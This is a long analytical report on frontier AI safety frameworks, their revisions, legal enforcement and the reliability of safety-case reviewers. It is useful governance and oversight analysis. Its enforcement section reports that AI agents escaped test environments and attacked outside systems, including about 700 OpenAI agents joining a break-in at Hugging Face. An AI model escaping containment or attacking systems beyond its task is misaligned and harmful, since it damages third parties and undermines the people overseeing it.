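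This makes sense for a single company, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But if every company reasons this way, they may all weaken their safeguards. To limit this danger, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit making it, and stay more protective than the other developer. If two companies both met the last condition, they couldn't undercut each other. Google has no such condition.

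Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic's unconditional promises still include its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

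METR's table predates this change and lists Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Anthropic still has such conditions, but they now apply mainly to models that could automate AI research, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and the chief executive or a deputy decides. Google sends proposed changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes Google's new lower thresholds but calls its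 governance section thin.

Anthropic relaxed or dropped several precise commitments from the early versions of its framework. The first version required tests every three months. Anthropic's public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's computing power to bring out its abilities, and a required safety margin that it had found no reliable way to measure.

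Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, and the new rules may well produce better tests. But anyone with the dates could have checked the three-month rule, while it takes expert judgement to decide whether a test matched "expected efforts of potential adversaries". A change log at least lets a reader compare a company with its own past, which is easier than comparing it with a competitor, as HSE found with oil platforms.

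A framework may also reveal little about the people who carry it out. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading the published framework, because it assigns duties to the advisory group and the company's leaders but doesn't say how many people should run the tests.

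### The first model OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI gave its highest rating, Critical, to a model for the first time in September 2026, though for hacking and not for biology. It had said in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but was still rewriting it in August. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had paused certain frontier training. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which Constantin says added about 20% to the computing power it needed.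 According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was also strengthening its security and its work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company gave its own model the most serious rating, Critical, and paused certain training as a result. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise to halt "further development", because the pause may or may not amount to that. The 2025 framework also doesn't specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI described its new safeguards in posts while it was dealing with Astra, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

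### Scoring the documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

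Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80% on audits and 0% on thresholds, and another did the reverse, each would average 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
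|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying what its competitors already do. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risks are still new. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

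The gap that most limits comparison is in risk tolerance, the maximum chance of a given harm that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any way to measure them. HSE's upper limit for workers may be too lax, but Steinzor could criticise it because it was stated. A company that states no limit still sets one indirectly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what it is.

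Many companies also promise only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so they can keep the promise without doing anything.

One objection is that these scores measure the quality of documents rather than safety. A company could raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying the best passage on each subject from its competitors, without running any more tests. A careful company that writes little down would score badly. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which follow a proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study.

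Stelling and colleagues concede much of this, including that companies may not do in practice what they commit to on paper, that the scores measure whether commitments are present and not how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. They reply that laws increasingly treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so it matters what the documents commit companies to do. When one company makes a specific promise, others find it harder to argue that it is impractical. Readers can also check each score against the quotations.

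This is a good defence of the study as a measure of what outsiders can check. A low score is fairly strong evidence that a company has made few promises that anyone could show it had broken, but a high score would be weak evidence that its models are safe, just as an accepted safety case was weak evidence that an oil platform's valves worked. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so they don't cover changes Anthropic and Google have made since.

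### What the law now fixes

European law imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" (large-scale) risks. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a Code of Practice. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What every developer must provide | A safety framework, and a Model Report on each model it covers | A published framework that covers a list of subjects |
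| Rule on thresholds | Measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached | A description of how the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
| What the developer chooses | Where to put the levels and how to test for them | Where to put the thresholds and how to test for them |
| Who sees the framework | The EU's AI Office sees it in full, and the public may see a summary | Anyone can read the published version |

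The Model Report is the closest of these documents to a safety case. OpenAI says it records the results of its risk assessment in the report and reviews the report for its most capable models every six months. It says it also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. These conditions are much like a list of defeaters. If every developer sent such a list to the AI Office, officials could compare the lists even if the companies had used different tests.

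New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, much as British rules require an oil company to follow its own safety case. But HSE can reject a weak safety case before the company starts work, while SB 53 lets developers choose their own commitments. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to break.

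It also gives them a reason to keep their legal promises separate from their other ones. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Only the Preparedness Framework contains the explicit promise to halt development at Critical. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Outsiders who compare the companies' best-known frameworks may therefore be comparing promises that the law doesn't directly enforce.

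OpenAI's two documents also define harm differently. The legal one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the other. Yet the two main biological thresholds have the same wording in both. This suggests OpenAI didn't derive the thresholds from a particular amount of harm.

An outsider can already use the public documents to check one European rule, the Code's requirement of at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's legal framework has the same wording as Critical, which Astra has reached. Unless the full version that the AI Office receives has a higher level, OpenAI needs to add one. This check is possible because the Code's requirement is precise and OpenAI used the same words in both documents.

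### Enforcement up to December 2026

The main cases so far concern AI agents that attacked other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

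California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A court could accept or reject that claim whether or not OpenAI had followed its framework.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). The Next Web reported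 in October that some lawyers think a research exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests. The reported concern is how the companies contain and test their models, not whether they broke their own frameworks.

A case about OpenAI's framework would be hard to decide. For models rated High for cybersecurity, as its recent models had been, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a model acting on its own to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". METR counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another during the July test. That is a large number, but OpenAI doesn't define the phrase and could argue that a test isn't a deployment. If the framework had set a limit, such as 100 agents running at once for any purpose, an investigator could have compared it with the logs.

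## Can reviewers agree, and can they see the evidence?

Two investigators checking a log against a limit of 100 agents would almost always get the same answer, but most claims in safety documents need more judgement. A common structure helps outsiders compare such claims only if competent reviewers judge them similarly and can see the supporting evidence.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

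Greenwell, Knight and colleagues wrote *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* to list the kinds of faulty reasoning that appear in safety cases, but their study also provides some useful evidence about reviewers. Two of them separately read three published cases, marked every step they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Faults found by reviewer A | Faults found by reviewer B | Faults found by both |
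|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 of 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Managing all of Europe's airspace as one system | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 of 14 |

The two reviewers found 45 faults between them, but only 8 (18%) were on both lists. Each reviewer found about 30% of the faults on the other's list. If each also found about 30% of all the faults, the two together missed about half.

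Part of the gap arises because the reviewers counted repeated faults differently. The first case repeated one faulty step 15 times, and B marked every instance while A marked only the first few. But even if we count that step as a single fault, the reviewers agreed on only 5 of 31 faults. Each reviewer also marked two passages in the first case for ambiguous or misleading language, but they had no passage in common.

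The faults were often plain once someone pointed them out. The first case contained four reasons for the claim that the training for flight crews was well designed, but three of them showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. Both reviewers noticed that the airspace case did not cover what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller's area to the next. They also agreed that the radioactive waste case was the most convincing of the three. Reviewers may therefore roughly agree on how good a case is while giving its author very different lists of things to fix.

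This was a small study. The reviewers weren't experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, two of the cases were preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement. Still, a regulator that assigns one reviewer to each company should expect the objections to depend heavily on who the reviewer is.

These reviewers disagreed even though the first case presented its argument in nine pages of diagrams, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Nobody gave other reviewers the same argument in prose, so we can't tell from this study whether the diagrams helped. In security, a related field, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. That result may not apply to GSN, whose boxes contain sentences.

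### Agreement on a fixed scale

Reviewers agree more often when they have a short scale and a list of what counts as evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, working from frozen copies of the same files. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases (60%), a real improvement on the 25% expected if they had picked ratings at random. They were within one level of each other in 29 cases, but this is less impressive than it looks because random ratings would be that close about 63% of the time.

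The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a control but no file showed it in operation. For example, a company's documentation might say that it scans its software for known weaknesses, although no automatic check blocks the release of software that fails the scan. The two assessors might then disagree about whether the description deserves credit. Unclear cases received the lower rating, which also gives companies a reason to supply better evidence.

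A reviewer may not even agree with their own earlier judgement. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step again, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. A one-point difference between two companies could therefore come from the reviewer's own inconsistency.

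### Turning an argument into a score

Some engineers hope that calculation can make reviews more consistent. A reviewer rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a single figure for confidence in the main claim. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases and reviewed the ways of evaluating them. Graydon and Holloway of NASA then tested twelve proposals for calculating confidence. They made nine produce implausible results but had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three.

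One of Graydon and Holloway's examples concerns a system with 21 hazards. The method rates evidence from 0 to 1 according to how well it supports its claim. The evidence for each of the first 20 hazards starts at 0.8. They then cut the rating for hazard 20 to 0.05, as if a check had failed.

| Version of the safety case | Hazards listed | Rating of the evidence for hazard 20 | Score for the main claim |
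|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 21 | 0.8 | 0.801 |
| Almost no support for one hazard | 21 | 0.05 | 0.765 |
| The same, with the first 19 hazards listed as one | 3 | 0.05 | 0.079 |

In the second version, 19 well-supported hazards hide the one that isn't well supported, and the method would still accept the case. The third version describes the same system with the same evidence and differs only in the number of lines in its list of hazards, but its score is about a tenth as high and the method would reject it.

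Scores like these can't rank two companies. If developer A lists 21 hazards and developer B describes the same hazards in three lines, A could score ten times higher even if their systems were identical. A company could also raise its score by splitting the hazards for which it has good evidence into smaller ones, without making anything safer.

Another of the nine methods gave the same result for two systems whose risks differed by a factor of at least 100,000. In one system the common failures were trivial and the rare ones were catastrophic, and in the other it was the reverse. The method used separate lists of how often failures happened and how bad they were, and these lists were the same for both systems.

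A third method rated a company's list of hazards partly by whether there was information on the competence of the staff who wrote it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent. A file documenting their incompetence would count as information on their competence, so their hazard list could still earn a very high rating. Any checklist that covers only whether a record exists, and not what it contains, has this weakness.

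### The reply from Assurance 2.0

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) answer that most of these problems come from scoring arguments that should not have been scored. In their method, reviewers first check that each claim follows from the ones below it and deal with every known defeater. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A case with no good evidence for hazard 20 would fail the first check, so it would not receive a score of 0.765.

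This is a good answer to the problem of strong evidence hiding weak evidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer on splitting hazards. Suppose a safety case has two claims, one at 95% confidence and one at 50%, and the method averages them to get 72.5%. If the author splits the first claim into ten parts and gives each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because an assessor should have less confidence in each part than in the whole. A careful assessor may lower the confidence in each part, but the formula doesn't require it, and a company that wants a higher score has a reason not to.

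They used to multiply the confidence in each supporting claim, but no longer recommend this for general use because large arguments always end up with very low scores and the shape of the argument makes little difference to the score.

Bloomfield and Rushby think scores can help people compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. This seems reasonable within one company, since the same team can rate all the arguments in the same way. Between companies, a reader can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the systems, the assessors or the way each author divided the claims. Graydon and Holloway sensibly propose testing any scoring method by giving several people the same argument and seeing whether their scores are similar. They add that a method that always reported "medium" would pass this test but be useless.

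*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It found confidence hard to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, it proposes a Delphi study in which AI models play all the experts. In a Delphi study, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. Models could repeat this at little expense, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

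### Grading AI frameworks from A to F

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that graders give a framework a letter grade on each of seven criteria, instead of a single score, using 21 more specific indicators as a guide. Under credibility, for example, one indicator is whether the framework explains how its thresholds, tests and safeguards would together keep risk acceptable. The table's last column suggests what a grader would most need to see.

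| Criterion | Question for the grader | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | The research behind its thresholds and safeguards |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | The framework itself |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Budgets, staffing and test methods |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Records of past decisions |
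| Empowerment | Do the people who carry it out have enough power? | Interviews with those people |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | The framework itself |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? | Their reports |

Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to use the rubric:

1. **Survey.** Outside researchers grade the framework separately. This makes the grades more independent of the company and reveals how far the graders disagree.
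2. **Delphi study.** The graders fill in a survey, discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then change their grades.
3. **Audit.** A third party grades the framework after seeing confidential information and talking to key staff.

Suppose five graders in a survey give a company B, C, C, D and D for robustness, and after a workshop all five give C. They may have learned of passages they had missed, or they may have deferred to the most confident person in the room. Publishing both rounds of grades, with the reasons for each change, would help readers tell which happened.

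Only the audit can properly answer the questions about compliance and empowerment. For example, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's preparedness team no longer existed, an auditor could have asked to meet the team.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. For example, a framework with "notable" areas for improvement gets a C, and one with "major" areas gets a D. The rubric gives all seven criteria equal weight. A company with an A for transparency and an F for credibility has clearly described a plan that wouldn't work, and averaging the two grades would hide this. Stelling and colleagues used 65 narrower criteria in their study of twelve frameworks, partly because a company can't work out what to do from broad ones such as robustness.

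### What the reviewer is allowed to see

Reviewers can confirm only what their access allows, however good the scale is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies and calls for auditors to have deep, secure and timely access to information. If each audit stated its level, readers could judge how much to rely on a favourable report, which might be based on a day reading a summary or months examining the logs.

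Developer B's claim that its cars passed 10,000 simulated scenarios shows what each kind of access adds.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary | B makes the claim | Nearly everything behind it |
| The full confidential safety case | The reasoning holds if the evidence is sound | The evidence may be false or incomplete |
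| The raw evidence, including complete logs | The reported results match the files, and no runs are missing | The simulator may not predict what happens on the road |
| Live tests of the current cars | The cars behave as the simulator predicts in the situations tested | Rare failures, and situations nobody tested |

Access to raw evidence is useful only if the reviewer can choose what to look at. Suppose B ran 12,000 scenarios and left 2,000 that went badly out of its report. If the reviewer picks 20 runs at random from the simulator's own log and looks for them in the report, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be missing. But if B supplies only the files for the 10,000 runs it reported, the reviewer can check every one without discovering that any are missing.

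If a developer gives an auditor only the final test scores for an AI model, the auditor has to trust the developer about how many times it ran the test. With the complete log, the auditor could count the attempts, and with access to the model, the auditor could test it on new questions.

A developer can give an auditor full access without making all the material public. The auditor can study a model's weaknesses in private and publish which claims it checked, what it saw and what it concluded. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would know what the verdict was based on.

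An audit also goes out of date. If B updated its software every month, a yearly live test would cover one version in twelve. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. For B, this could mean a smaller check of every update and a full check whenever an update changes how the car detects pedestrians.

### Who the reviewer works for

Companies often choose and pay their own reviewers, as with most of Europe's rail assessors. A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even if every reviewer is honest, a company can benefit from choosing among them. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. A company that can try up to three reviewers, and stop when one says yes, has a 49% chance of getting that system passed.

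A regulator could prevent this by choosing the reviewer itself and charging the company for the work. It could also let the company choose but require it to disclose every reviewer it has hired, including any it dismissed. *Frontier AI Auditing* examines the risks of having the audited company pay, and the alternatives. Independence from the company isn't enough, though. QinetiQ didn't build the Nimrod, but it signed off the manufacturer's work without reading the reports.

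Licensing evaluators is another possible safeguard, and American politicians have begun to argue about it. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

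A licence can keep out people with no relevant training or with a financial interest in the result, but experience in chemical safety suggests it won't make reviewers agree. The Flemish experts whose results differed so widely all had government recognition, and the work of Dutch licence holders was uneven too. A licence earned by finding faults in a sample safety case would be more informative than one earned, like the Dutch licence, by attending a short course.

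Regulators also need enough staff to do the reading. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer who checked one of those documents each working day would need almost two years. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers of such cases may concentrate on the presentation because the argument is so hard to extract.

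AI models could take over some of this work. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases and similar documents from health care, car making and computing. The models were useful assistants, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do. A regulator that used a model to review a safety case from that model's developer would also have to consider whether the model was impartial.

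A regulator could test its reviewers, human or AI, by planting known faults in a safety case and counting how many each reviewer finds. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar trial with students and engineers, to see whether a list of 33 common fallacies would help them spot faulty arguments. A regulator could trust two reviewers with a real case much more if each caught 90% of the planted faults and they missed different ones than if each caught 30%.
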